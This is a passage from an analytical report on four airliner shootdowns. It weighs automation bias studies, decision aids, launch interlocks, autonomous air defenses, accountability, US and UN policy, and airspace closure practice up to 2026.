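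The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed 8.5% of their answers after advice from a source described as well tested and 4.6% after advice from one described as still in testing, whether the source was an AI or a human. It was sensible to use this information, but the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate, so the cadets' extra confidence in it was unwarranted. Patriot crews were in a similar position in 2003, after the Army had taught them to trust a system with known faults.

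The study's figures for rejecting correct advice are less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report this outcome in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians', and conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. But they seem to have counted people who did not need the advice. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it (236 × 5 × 4/9). The researchers analyzed 516, so they apparently included nearly all of them, even when the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI. A cadet who was right from the start and kept his answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

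They also cite the Vincennes as a case of rejected advice, writing that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner as civilian. But Aegis did not identify aircraft types, so the crew had not received any automated identification of the contact as an airliner.

Studies in other fields have found mixed effects of experience on reliance on automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes findings that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation when reading mammograms. In a 1998 study, however, more experienced pilots were more likely to miss a problem that the automation had failed to report. Experts may be better at spotting wrong advice, but they may also have learned from long use that the machine rarely needs checking.

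### From volunteers to crews under attack

Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public could stand in for military personnel because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to identify aircraft differently. The cadets' results weaken that argument, but they don't show how trained operators would behave, since the cadets were students who completed a survey in about 12 minutes for a little course credit.

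The task differed from air defense. Participants compared the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, whereas a radar crew can rarely see the aircraft. They could answer only "friend" or "enemy", so they did not have to recognize an airliner and could not leave a contact unidentified. They also did not have to decide whether to fire, and they lost little by being wrong.

Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A Patriot operator may see the computer's label as soon as a contact appears, and may never form an independent judgment. The experiments could not measure how often this happens, or how often people overlook a threat because the machine gave no alert. The experiments may therefore have underestimated automation bias.

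A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time over ten rounds, whereas a military system may work for months without a serious identification error.

Fear of blame could also influence a crew in ways a survey cannot reproduce. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that decision aids are particularly vulnerable to ethical problems involving automation and accountability, and that designers do not always recognize them. An operator who overrules a correct warning may get people killed and have to explain why he ignored the machine, while one who accepts a wrong warning can at least say he followed it. Even so, the captain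 of the Gettysburg was criticized for relying too much on his ship's technology.

The Navy's experiments came closer to real conditions. Experienced officers worked in teams, used realistic displays and had to follow several contacts at once, but they knew that no missile would hit them. Hutchins and colleagues note that stress reduces working memory, so an arrow showing that a contact is climbing might help more in combat than in the simulator. The panel of evidence for and against a threat could help less, because it takes time to read. Officers in the test found it substantially helpful when they had time, but a crew with less than a minute might not look at it.

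## Whether automation would have prevented these shootdowns

In the experiments, a person always made the final decision. Engineers could also build a machine that stops a crew from firing, or one that fires without waiting for a crew. Either might have changed what happened to the four airliners.

### Three designs

Suppose the decision aid shows a contact's speed, whether it is climbing, and any transponder reply the equipment can receive, but leaves the decision to a person.

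An interlock also leaves the decision to fire to a person, but it can block the launch. One type could block it if the radar contact sends a civil transponder code and no military one, flies slower than 500 knots, and is climbing or level. Another could block it until a permission message arrives from a higher command.

The third design identifies contacts and fires by itself, following rules that people wrote in advance. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* lists the Pentagon's three levels of autonomy as semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous. The decision aid and the interlocks fit the semi-autonomous level because a person chooses the target. The third design is operator-supervised if somebody can stop it in time and autonomous otherwise.

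Nobody appears to have tested these designs on the four cases, so all the outcomes in the table are inferences. The word "presumably" marks inputs that are also inferred.

| Flight | Inputs | Decision aid | Interlocks | System that fires by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Correct altitude, speed and civil code; no answer to warnings | Corrects the report of a descent, but may not change the decision | Airliner interlock blocks the shot; link interlock does not, because the admiral agreed | Depends on its rule for contacts "assumed hostile" |
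| Malaysia Airlines 17 | Altitude; presumably a poor speed reading and no civil code | Helps if it has a civil transponder receiver | Airliner interlock needs the same receiver; link interlock depends on who was in command | Fires if it attacks whatever fails the IFF query |
| Ukraine International 752 | Direction wrong by 107 degrees; presumably speed and a rough altitude; no answer from the center, by Iran's account | Repeats the wrong direction unless it checks its alignment | Link interlock blocks the shot; airliner interlock needs a civil code | May fire if it relies on direction, or hold fire if it relies on the climb |
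| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | Not public | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; the launcher may already have been in an automatic mode |

### Iran Air 655 and the rule for unknown contacts

The Vincennes' computer already had the airliner's altitude and civilian transponder code, so a decision aid would only have needed to display them clearly. An upward arrow beside the radar contact would have shown that the plane was climbing, contrary to the reports that it was descending. If the aid had also ignored transponder replies that it could not match to a contact, the crew would have had much less reason to report an F-14.

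Better data might still not have saved the airliner, since Crowe thought the "assumed hostile" label alone obliged the captain to treat the aircraft like a fighter. In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report, he wrote that Rogers had every right to connect it with the gunboats "until proved otherwise". A captain who follows that rule needs evidence to hold fire. Better data would help him, but he may still shoot at a contact that a captain who presumes unknown aircraft are harmless would leave alone.

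The designers of a system that fires by itself have to decide in advance whether it should presume an unidentified contact is hostile or civilian. If the rule were to fire at any contact "assumed hostile" that ignored warnings and came within ten miles, the system would have fired at about 0654:22Z, when the airliner was ten miles away, even with perfect data and no frightened crew. The Vincennes launched its first missile at that moment. An exception for contacts that send a civil transponder code and climb steadily would have spared the airliner, but it would also have spared a fighter that did the same.

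The airliner interlock would have blocked the shot, because Flight 655 met all its conditions. But a navy that expects captains to defend their ships would probably insist on an override, and Rogers might have used it because he believed he was facing a fighter. Even so, the display could have shown him why the launch was blocked when he had no clear view of the evidence himself.

The link interlock would have made no difference if it accepted the admiral's spoken agreement. If it had required the admiral to have a working data link, it would have saved the airliner, but it would also have stopped the cruiser from firing at a real attacker that morning.

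### Ukraine International 752 and the wrong direction

An automated aid that used the launcher's own bearings would have had the same 107-degree error. It might have made matters worse by labeling the contact "approaching from the west", which an operator could mistake for an independent finding.

Software could have caught the launcher's alignment error by checking its bearings against an outside reference, such as a satellite compass, although jamming can disable one. It could also have compared radar contacts with departures from the nearby airport. If the launcher's radar was on during the four earlier departures, each airliner would have been missing from its expected position while a contact with a similar speed and climb appeared 107 degrees away. If the radar was off, as Iran claims, the software would have had less than a minute to detect the error.

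If Iran's account is true, the link interlock is the form of automation that would most clearly have prevented the shootdown. It would have blocked the launch, which broke the rule against firing without the coordination center's permission. The interlock would have to wait for an actual permission message, because a radio can work while nobody at the other end has time to answer. If somebody did give permission, contrary to Iran's account, the interlock would have allowed the launch.

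The third design's effect is harder to predict. A rule that compared the contact's climb with the low, level flight of a cruise missile might have spared the airliner, if the launcher measured altitude accurately enough. A rule based on direction and closing speed might have fired sooner than the operator did, because the software would not have waited 20 seconds for an answer.

### Malaysia Airlines 17 and the missing receiver

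The Buk's radar could probably show the contact's height, but height alone would not have been enough to tell an airliner from a bomber. An automated system that blocked launches at targets above 30,000 feet would have protected the airliner, but it would also have let Ukrainian bombers fly safely above that height, well within the missile's range.

Speed would have helped even less, especially if the launcher measured only how fast the contact was approaching. A long, steady course at constant altitude would have been some evidence that the contact was an airliner, though a bomber on its way to a target can fly the same way.

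Civil transponder data would probably have been enough to raise serious doubt that the radar contact was hostile. People could follow the flight on their phones, so a civil receiver connected to the launcher's display could have shown a flight number beside the contact. An interlock could have used the same data to block a launch against an airliner.

But somebody would have had to install the receiver and leave the interlock in place. The people who sent the launcher across the border without its usual companion vehicles might not have accepted a device that limited what it could shoot at. With a link interlock, somebody would also have had to decide whose permission counted, a question investigators have never been able to answer.

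A launcher that fired by itself at every contact that failed a Russian IFF query would have been extremely dangerous under an air route.

### What is missing for Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

A decision aid might have saved Flight 8243 if the crew mistook it for a drone, because an airliner normally flies faster than a propeller-driven drone, even when approaching to land. But if a technical fault sent the missiles astray, better identification would not have helped.

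If the unverified letter about a telephone order is genuine, a link interlock might have accepted that order and permitted the launch.

Nobody has established how much automation the launcher near Grozny was using. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) lists the Pantsir-S1 among several short-range systems with a reported response time of about six seconds from detection to engagement in automatic mode. If the launcher was in that mode, the shootdown may have been a failure of automation rather than one that automation could have prevented. A recording of the launcher's mode, the contact it selected and the commands it received would do much to settle this.

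### Would a machine without fear do better?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could behave better than people in some kinds of combat. He argues that they need not have emotions that cloud their judgment, and that they can combine more information from more sources in the time available. He gives the Vincennes as an example, because software would not distort or neglect contradictory data as people may under stress. He does not think autonomous weapons are suitable for every military task.

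The altitude error fits his argument well even if scenario fulfillment is the wrong explanation. If the crew mixed up two track numbers, as Rogers believed, software could also have avoided that mistake by keeping each altitude attached to its own contact, without relying on people to match a spoken number to the right aircraft.

Fear can also lead a crew to fire on too little evidence. Suppose the operator near Tehran was protecting only his own crew of four, and the contact was either a missile or an airliner with 176 people on board. If all lives count equally and firing would certainly save the crew, he should fire only if the probability of a missile is above 176/180, or about 98%. Few frightened people would apply that threshold, but software could. If a missile would also have killed 100 people nearby, the threshold falls to 63% (176/280), so the software would still need information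 about what it was defending.

Critics can reply that software has its own version of scenario fulfillment, since its designers decide in advance what an attack looks like. In 2003, the Patriot computer's criteria for a hostile missile were so broad that a friendly jet met them. Arkin's side can fairly answer that engineers can inspect and test those criteria before a war, which nobody can do with a frightened operator's expectations. But finding a fault depends on thinking of the right test. Engineers can now easily propose a trial with a launcher misaligned by 107 degrees, but it is harder to anticipate faults that have not yet destroyed an airliner.

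Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. He is more concerned that identical machines will keep repeating the same mistake until they run out of ammunition or somebody stops them, whereas two people in the same position may act differently.

Ten airliners, counting Flight 752, left Tehran's international airport during the six hours or so after the launcher arrived. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly shot down by a tired crew, the chance of losing at least one would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, and the average loss would be 0.1 airliners. If software controlled all the launchers, with a 1% chance of a fault that made them fire at every departure, the average loss would be the same, but it would come entirely from a 1% chance of losing all ten.

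If somebody would switch the system off after the first shootdown, the shared fault becomes the lesser danger, with an average loss of 0.01 airliners. Scharre's argument is therefore strongest where machines act too quickly or in too many places for anyone to intervene.

People can share faults too, such as the 1988 instruction to presume that aircraft coming out of Iran were hostile. But people had some chance of questioning the label, as the officer on the Vincennes did by suggesting that the aircraft might be commercial. Software that followed the instruction literally would have treated every such aircraft as hostile, unless its designers had included a way to check the label.

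### When human control exists only on paper

Bode and Watts doubt that keeping a person in charge is worth much in practice. They examined 28 air defense systems and concluded that armed forces had gradually turned operators from active controllers into supervisors of machines. Operators are left with a small but almost impossible job, since they must follow a complicated system, notice when it is wrong and intervene within seconds. Bode and Watts call such control "meaningless" because the systems are fast and complex, and each new automated function leaves the operator less to decide.

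"Meaning-less Human Control" sets three conditions for real control. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses. He must also understand the situation around him. Finally, he must be able to examine the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it, and to abort the attack if necessary. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell well short of these conditions, because they could not see the wider airspace and had about a minute to question how the system had classified the aircraft.

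Flight 655 is weaker evidence for their view. Bode and Watts point out that the Sides did not have Aegis and did not fire, which might suggest that the more automated ship did worse. But the Sides was in less danger, and the altitude data from Aegis were correct. Bode and Watts could reply that accurate data help little if the crew cannot find them in time. That is a good argument for a better display, but hardly an argument against more automation.

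An article in War on the Rocks starts from a similar observation but concludes that when a ship must defend itself at superhuman speed, having a person in the loop can work less well than leaving him out. It argues that human control at such speeds may be impossible, or an illusion that distracts people from other ways of making AI safer. Bode and Watts, by contrast, want international law to forbid systems that leave people with no real control. They see the demand for faster reactions as partly self-fulfilling, because each side's automation makes the next engagement faster.

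The airliner cases do not force a choice between these positions, because none of the airliners was approaching too fast for people to respond. The crews felt urgency only because they thought the planes might be attackers. One compromise would be to let a system fire by itself only at contacts moving much faster than any airliner. *Robots and Respect*, an article on the ethics of autonomous weapons, argues that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics usually admit, but that something is still ethically wrong with it.

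A minimum target speed for automatic fire would have excluded all four airliners. It would also have excluded most cruise missiles and drones, which the crews near Tehran and Grozny were apparently watching for. It would not make every automatic shot safe, since the missile that destroyed an American F/A-18 in 2003 may have been launched at a nonexistent ballistic missile.

### What an interlock costs

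An interlock that stops a launcher from firing at contacts with a civil code and an airliner's speed prevents some mistaken shootdowns, but it also lets some real attackers through. An enemy who learns of the rule can imitate an airliner to approach the launcher. The law of war forbids combatants to attack while posing as civilians, but a crew cannot count on an enemy obeying it.

US commanders in 1988 took seriously the possibility that an attacker would imitate an airliner. Crowe thought an attacker would probably prefer to fly in an air corridor if it confused his target, and US intelligence had reported Iranian efforts to prepare aircraft for suicide attacks. A message from the US defense attaché's office in Muscat, attached to Fogarty's report, had the subject line "Iranian aircraft mimics U.S. IFF squawks". The message concerns imitation of American aircraft rather than airliners, but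 an air force able to copy military codes could presumably also send a civil one.

A civil code quickly becomes weaker evidence that an aircraft is an airliner as more attackers imitate it. If 98% of airliners and 5% of attackers send one, the code multiplies the odds that the aircraft is an airliner by about 20. If half of attackers send one, it only doubles those odds.

An interlock may still be worth having. If it could either prevent the loss of an airliner with 290 people or let through an attacker that kills 100, it would save lives on average as long as the second event was less than 2.9 times as likely as the first. Only attackers that the crew would otherwise have stopped should count, because one that imitates an airliner well might have fooled the crew anyway. However, the ratio of the two likelihoods can change once enemies know about the interlock.

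Checking the code against flight plans would make it harder to imitate an airliner, since an attacker would have to fly where and when one was due. But the software would need to allow for delays as long as Flight 655's, and an attacker could arrive at any time within that allowance.

The link interlock is vulnerable in a different way, because an enemy who jams the link can keep every launcher that needs permission from firing. A Federation of American Scientists summary of the 2012 directive lists degraded communications and enemy cyberattacks, along with human error and software faults, among the possible causes of failure in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

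Getting an answer from headquarters takes time even when the link works. Suppose a Tor crew has the 49 seconds estimated earlier for an approaching cruise missile. If the crew needs 20 seconds to detect and report the contact, and its interceptor needs 17 seconds to reach the target, headquarters has about 12 seconds to answer. Headquarters could easily take longer if it must identify dozens of contacts at once.

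A more flexible interlock might let a crew without a link fire only at contacts that do not look like airliners. Near Tehran, that could have meant contacts flying fast at a few hundred feet, away from any runway. Flight 752 would probably have been safe, assuming the launcher could measure its height. The crew could still have defended itself against a low-flying cruise missile. An attacker flying higher would get through, so commanders would have to decide in advance how much risk to accept.

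### Who answers for a machine's mistake

If a system fires at an airliner by itself, its operator may not have made any decision about that aircraft. Investigators could instead look at the officer who switched it on, the engineers who wrote its criteria or the officials who approved it. Each could plausibly say the error arose elsewhere. Some philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Even without autonomous weapons, an investigation can hold nobody responsible, as when Fogarty found nobody in the Navy culpable. Or one person may take most of the blame, as the launcher's commander did in Iran. A person kept in the firing process mainly for appearance's sake might likewise be blamed for a decision that a machine had largely made.

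Witnesses raised this problem at a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said a person may formally make the final decision without the time or information to challenge the machine's recommendation.

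Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, suggested asking whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterward. Conventional software can do fairly well on this test, as the Vincennes' tapes showed. He warned that small changes in input can greatly change the output of AI based on statistical inference, and that it may be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

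Recordings help only if investigators can see them, and more automation would not have made Iran share the launcher's recorders. Even willing governments need people to examine the data. According to Military Times, the US Defense Department's inspector general reported in May 2026 that the department's program on civilian harm had lost staff and funding for its data platform. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting of civilians.

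### What US policy requires

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule covers semi-autonomous as well as autonomous weapons, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording of the 2012 version instead of clarifying it.

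The directive is more specific about preparation, requiring rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic tests and suitable training. The Department of Defense adds in its summary that people who authorize or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The 2023 revision added a decision flowchart for officials and a working group to guide them, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

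The directive could therefore allow all three designs, depending on what counts as appropriate judgment. The directive also exempts from its special senior-level review some operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. These systems can include a ship's air defenses, so the policy relies a good deal on testing and training.

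Officials do not always know whether such safeguards will continue after a system enters service. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey was too small to represent the Pentagon's other AI projects. But monitoring matters in air defense, where Patriot's IFF had performed badly for years before the 2003 shootdowns.

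The policy is under revision. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The deadline fell in early September, but the 2023 directive was still the reference point at the hearing later that month.

Members of Congress have also tried to require human judgment by law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defense bill to keep lethal force under human authority. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not define human judgment. A system that gives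 its crew six seconds to press a stop button might therefore still comply.

Three of the four airliners were shot down by Russian-made launchers, which no US directive covers, and international rules are at an earlier stage. In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats got two requirements removed from a UN draft on autonomous weapons: that a person verify targets chosen by AI, and that the weapons operate predictably and reliably, according to a Washington Post report relayed by UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. The Post relied on three anonymous participants, and the draft was not binding, according to RBC-Ukraine's *США і Росія домоглися, щоб людина не перевіряла обрані ШІ військові цілі*. Governments planned to discuss in November whether to begin formal negotiations that could lead to a binding treaty.

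## Keeping airliners away from air defenses that may fire

Closing airspace keeps airliners out of range, so it protects them even if the air defense crew is frightened, the software is faulty or the launcher's display is misaligned. None of the four airliners had this protection, and each was flying with air traffic controllers' permission when the missiles were fired.

ICAO's *Risk Assessment Manual for Civil Aircraft Operations Over or Near Conflict Zones* (2023) lists four civil aircraft destroyed by surface-to-air missiles, excluding shoulder-fired weapons: Iran Air 655, Malaysia Airlines 17, Ukraine International 752 and the Siberia Airlines flight of 2001. ICAO knows of no documented case of someone knowingly firing such a missile at a civil aircraft. If that is right, the main danger comes from people who do not mean to hit an airliner, and the surest defense is to keep airliners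 far from these missiles.

### Who can close airspace and who can only warn

Every state may restrict or close the airspace over its own territory, but it cannot compel another state to do the same. Nobody can deny aircraft access to airspace over the high seas, although the state that provides air traffic control there can mark danger areas. In 1988 Iran could have held Flight 655 on the ground at Bandar Abbas, while the United States could only warn pilots about its ships.

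A government can forbid its own airlines to enter another country's airspace, if its laws allow that, or it can merely advise them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes conflict zone bulletins that may contain recommendations to airlines.

The airline makes the final decision on whether to fly over or near a conflict zone. ICAO's standards require it to assess the risk before beginning such a flight, and ICAO warns airlines not to skip their own assessment just because a state has left its airspace open.

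In principle, any of these parties can keep an airliner out of danger, but each can assume that another knows more. According to the Dutch Safety Board, 61 operators from 32 countries flew over eastern Ukraine between 14 and 17 July 2014. The Board found that none of the parties had recognized the risk to airliners, as it recalls in *Following up the recommendations in the MH17 report takes time*. If most airlines were relying on Ukraine's decision to leave the route open, a flight planner who took their flights as 61 separate judgments that the route was safe would have been counting Ukraine's judgment many times.

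ICAO's flow chart for risk assessments still prompts airlines to ask what other operators are doing, which is useful only if those operators have assessed the risk themselves.

### Reasons to keep flying

The state that manages the airspace usually knows most about its own launchers, but it has reasons to keep the airspace open. States charge airlines for crossing their airspace, and Smithsonian Magazine noted that the Dutch investigators did not address whether this income had influenced Ukraine. A closure can also reveal a military plan. If Iran had closed its airspace before firing missiles at American troops in January 2020, the Americans might have expected the attack, but this reason for staying open no longer applied once the missiles had landed.

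Foreign authorities may hold back because much of the information they need is classified. In 2015, ICAO opened a central repository for conflict zone warnings. States were reluctant to share and posted fewer and fewer warnings, and airlines and air traffic control providers told ICAO in a survey that they could get suitable information elsewhere. ICAO closed the repository, and in November 2017 it also gave up a library of links to national warnings. In OPSGROUP's *Assessing the Risk*, however, a pilots' group describes the quality and reliability of information as a huge obstacle to safety.

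An airline that avoids a conflict zone pays for extra fuel and may have to carry fewer passengers or less cargo. A competitor that flies through the zone avoids those costs, and nearly all of its flights pass without any sign that the route was a mistake.

### Warning signs before the four shootdowns

In all four cases, somebody knew of fighting or an expected attack before the airliner came within range.

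| Flight | Sign of danger | Time before the first missile exploded | Protection in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Gunboats reportedly fire on a US helicopter | 40 minutes | US notice asking pilots to monitor distress frequencies |
| Malaysia Airlines 17 | Losses of military aircraft increase | About 11 weeks | Ban on civil flights below 32,000 feet |
| Ukraine International 752 | Iran fires ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq | About 4 hours 15 minutes | Military approval of departures |
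| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | Russian forces track Ukrainian drones | Not public | None known |

After the attack on the Stark in 1987, the United States issued a notice to airmen (NOTAM), a bulletin that alerts pilots to hazards. In it, the United States asked pilots over the Gulf to monitor the distress frequencies and warned that its ships might defend themselves against aircraft that approached without answering. The notice made pilots partly responsible for preventing a mistake by a ship's crew, but they could not learn from it that a gun battle had just begun near their route.

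If Flight 655 had left on time, it would probably have passed before the American ships opened fire. Holding it until the fighting ended would also have kept it safe. ICAO now expects any state whose forces are fighting to start coordinating with air traffic services. In 1988 that would have applied to both the American and Iranian governments, though Iranian commanders could presumably have called an Iranian airport more easily.

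Ukraine had much more time. It had banned civil flights below 32,000 feet, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and Flight 17 was a thousand feet above that limit. The limit makes sense against shoulder-fired missiles, some of which can reach more than 25,000 feet, but it is useless against a Buk missile.

Ukrainian authorities had reason to suspect that the separatists' side had more than shoulder-fired weapons. According to AirlineRatings' *Airspace should have been closed MH17 report claims*, the authorities themselves said that attackers had used long-range weapons against military aircraft in two cases. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that Ukraine had enough reason to close all the airspace over the east as a precaution, but 160 airliners crossed the area on the day of the MH17 crash before Ukraine closed it.

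An altitude limit also doesn't protect an airliner that can't stay above it. An airliner that loses cabin pressure has to descend quickly, and one with a failed engine may not be able to stay high. ICAO tells states to allow for such emergencies when they restrict airspace, because the pilot may have to enter the closed part.

Malaysia Airlines had prepared and operated the flight according to the rules. The Netherlands, where the flight began, was not responsible for advising the airline or its Dutch partner KLM about the route. The passengers could be left unprotected even if everyone except the missile crew followed the regulations.

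In a 2019 follow-up, the Board found that airlines had become more aware of the danger, but countries with armed conflict on their territory had hardly changed how they managed their airspace, according to NL Times' *Airlines more aware of risks above conflict zones after MH17* (2019). Less than a year later, Iran left Tehran's airport open while its air defense crews were expecting an attack.

Iran had the clearest reason to close its airspace because its launchers were on alert for American retaliation. Under ICAO's current guidance, a state should consider a temporary closure when the threat increases significantly, such as when the military alarm level is raised or an attack is expected. Iran instead relied on the military to approve departures. An overnight closure would have delayed the ten airliners that left after the launcher arrived, as well as any inbound flights. In *Safe flight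 routes*, published after this shootdown, the Board called for earlier decisions on flight bans.

According to FlightGlobal, Vladimir Putin said that three Ukrainian drones had crossed the border and that Russian forces were tracking them when Flight 8243 was hit. His account served Russia's interests, but it also raises the awkward question of how long the forces had been tracking the drones. A drone flying at 100 knots takes 36 minutes to cover 60 nautical miles. If the military had tracked the drones for close to that long, controllers could have sent the airliner away before it came within range of the Pantsir. Russia has not published when the tracking began.

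### Telling crews which contacts are civil

When a state leaves its airspace open, the next best protection is to tell launcher crews where the airliners are. ICAO calls for special arrangements between military units and air traffic controllers, including ways to identify civil aircraft. It also wants pilots near conflict zones to use their transponders, lights, radio altimeters and weather radars so that they are easier to recognize. Weather radar could have helped in 1988, because a ship's crew that detects a civil weather radar has positive evidence of an airliner and does not have to guess what the absence of radar signals means.

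A direct telephone line lets a controller warn the military about a flight or answer a question about a contact. This is quick if the controller can speak to the launcher crew. If the message has to pass through a coordination center and a headquarters, and three people each need 15 seconds to handle it, it takes 45 seconds. The operator near Tehran fired about that long after detecting Flight 752. It is safer for controllers to report each departure early than to wait for a crew to ask. Flight 752 received clearance to start its engines about 19 minutes before the operator detected it, which was long enough to pass a message through a slow chain if every link was working.

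Shared flight plans show which aircraft should be in the air and where, but they go out of date when a flight is late. Iran Air 655 took off when, according to the printed timetable, it should have been close to Dubai, so a crew checking the plan would have expected no airliner near Bandar Abbas. A message with the actual takeoff time corrects this. A false flight plan, or an attacker following a real one, is harder to deal with, and crews aware of this possibility may stop trusting the plans.

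Transponder data are more current, and an air defense crew can receive them directly or through air traffic control. But jamming can stop airliners' satellite-based position broadcasts, and false satellite signals can make an aircraft broadcast the wrong position. If false signals shifted an airliner's reported position by 20 miles, the air defense crew would see a civil label in one place and an unlabeled radar contact in another, and might conclude that the contact was an attacker.

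Controllers can catch an incorrect broadcast position by comparing it with a radar that measures the aircraft's position itself. The result also has to reach the launcher crew. Delays, overloaded lines and jamming are more likely during an attack, and the defenders may be doing the jamming, as the Russians were near Grozny. If controllers closed the airspace an hour earlier, keeping airliners out does not depend on a working link at the moment of firing.

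Correct identification would not always prevent a shootdown either, because an air defense crew aiming at an attacking aircraft may hit an airliner flying close to it. In February 2020, a month after the loss of Flight 752, an Airbus A320 with 172 people on board came under Syrian fire as it approached Damascus, according to Russia's defense ministry. TRT World reported that the plane landed safely at a Russian-run base. The ministry accused Israel of using civil aircraft as cover for its strikes, and the Israeli military declined to comment. Russia was Syria's ally, so its accusation needs independent support.

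### ICAO's guidance and the Safer Skies work

ICAO's manual recommends a "precautionary approach", in which states temporarily close airspace when a situation changes and their existing protections may no longer work, then assess the risk while it is closed. States should not wait for proof, because a shootdown would be bad enough to justify closure even when the probability is low.

The manual concentrates on long-range missiles and does not cover the low-altitude risk from shorter-range weapons such as shoulder-fired missiles, though ICAO says some of its conclusions may apply to them. This limit is awkward because the Tor and the Pantsir, which both fired at airliners near airports, are also short-range systems.

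Canada began the Safer Skies Initiative after the loss of Flight 752. Its consultative committee shares good practice, recommends standards and organizes an international forum. The members listed in 2023 included Canada, the Netherlands, the United States and several aviation associations, but not Iran, Russia or Ukraine. The committee can better inform foreign authorities and airlines, but it cannot close a belligerent's airspace.

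On 2 September 2026, ICAO announced it was updating this manual and its guidance on military activities, according to UNN's *ICAO issued statement on civil aviation safety in wars*. ICAO also asked states to improve coordination between military and civil authorities so that crews do not mistake civil aircraft for military targets.

### Flying near the Gulf war

EASA's warnings during the 2026 war are stricter than Ukraine's altitude limit of 2014. On 30 September EASA advised airlines to avoid part of Saudi airspace at every altitude and to take care in the rest of the region that Jeddah controllers manage. Xinhua's *EASA warns airlines to avoid parts of Saudi airspace amid regional escalation* (2026) lists misidentification of civil aircraft among EASA's reasons, along with missiles, drones, interceptions and falling debris. Houthi attacks had reached deeper into the country, including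 Riyadh, Tabuk and Yanbu, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU agency warns airlines to avoid Saudi airspace amid Houthi attacks*.

EASA later extended its warnings for Saudi Arabia, Iran, Iraq, Jordan and Lebanon to 31 January 2027. Interfax-Ukraine's *EASA продовжує рекомендації уникати повітряного простору низки близькосхідних країн* reports that EASA also advised airlines not to fly over the Persian Gulf or the Gulf of Oman. The shootdown of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March suggests that EASA is right to worry about misidentification.

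### Flying to Russia

On 1 September 2026, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky told airlines and insurers that his country's drones had made Russian airspace dangerous, but insisted that Ukraine was not targeting civil aviation. Ukraine notified ICAO the next day. Its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Ukraine was warning airlines because Russia refused to, according to *Ukraine formally notifies ICAO that Russian airspace is unsafe for civil aviation*.

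Ukraine would benefit if foreign airlines left Russia, so its warning was not neutral, though it could still be correct. Osprey Flight Solutions, which advises airlines on risk, expected daily attacks deep inside Russia through 2026, including near Moscow and St Petersburg. Cyprus Mail's *Moscow vows to avoid airspace disruption despite Zelenskiy’s aviation warning* (2026) describes this alert and reports that Russia's transport minister, Andrei Nikitin, replied that Russia had solutions and would not allow significant disruption. Osprey also named errors by Russian air defenses as a threat, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart.

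There is weak evidence of another such error near Moscow. UNN's *Near Moscow, air defense shot down a light-engine aircraft* cites unnamed Russian media reports that a crew mistook a light aircraft near Kolomna for a drone and shot it down, killing the two people on board. A small, slow aircraft looks much more like a drone on radar than an airliner does, so even a confirmed case would be little evidence about the risk to airline passengers.

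Russia's airports close for short periods during alerts. In the first two days of September, Vnukovo airport in Moscow closed for more than three hours and then for more than five. On 2 September, Vnukovo and Sheremetyevo together had 43 cancelled and 329 delayed flights. Foreign airlines cancelled 27 flights to or from Moscow that day, more than twice as many as the day before, according to Capital's *Companiile aeriene încep să suspende zborurile către Rusia*.

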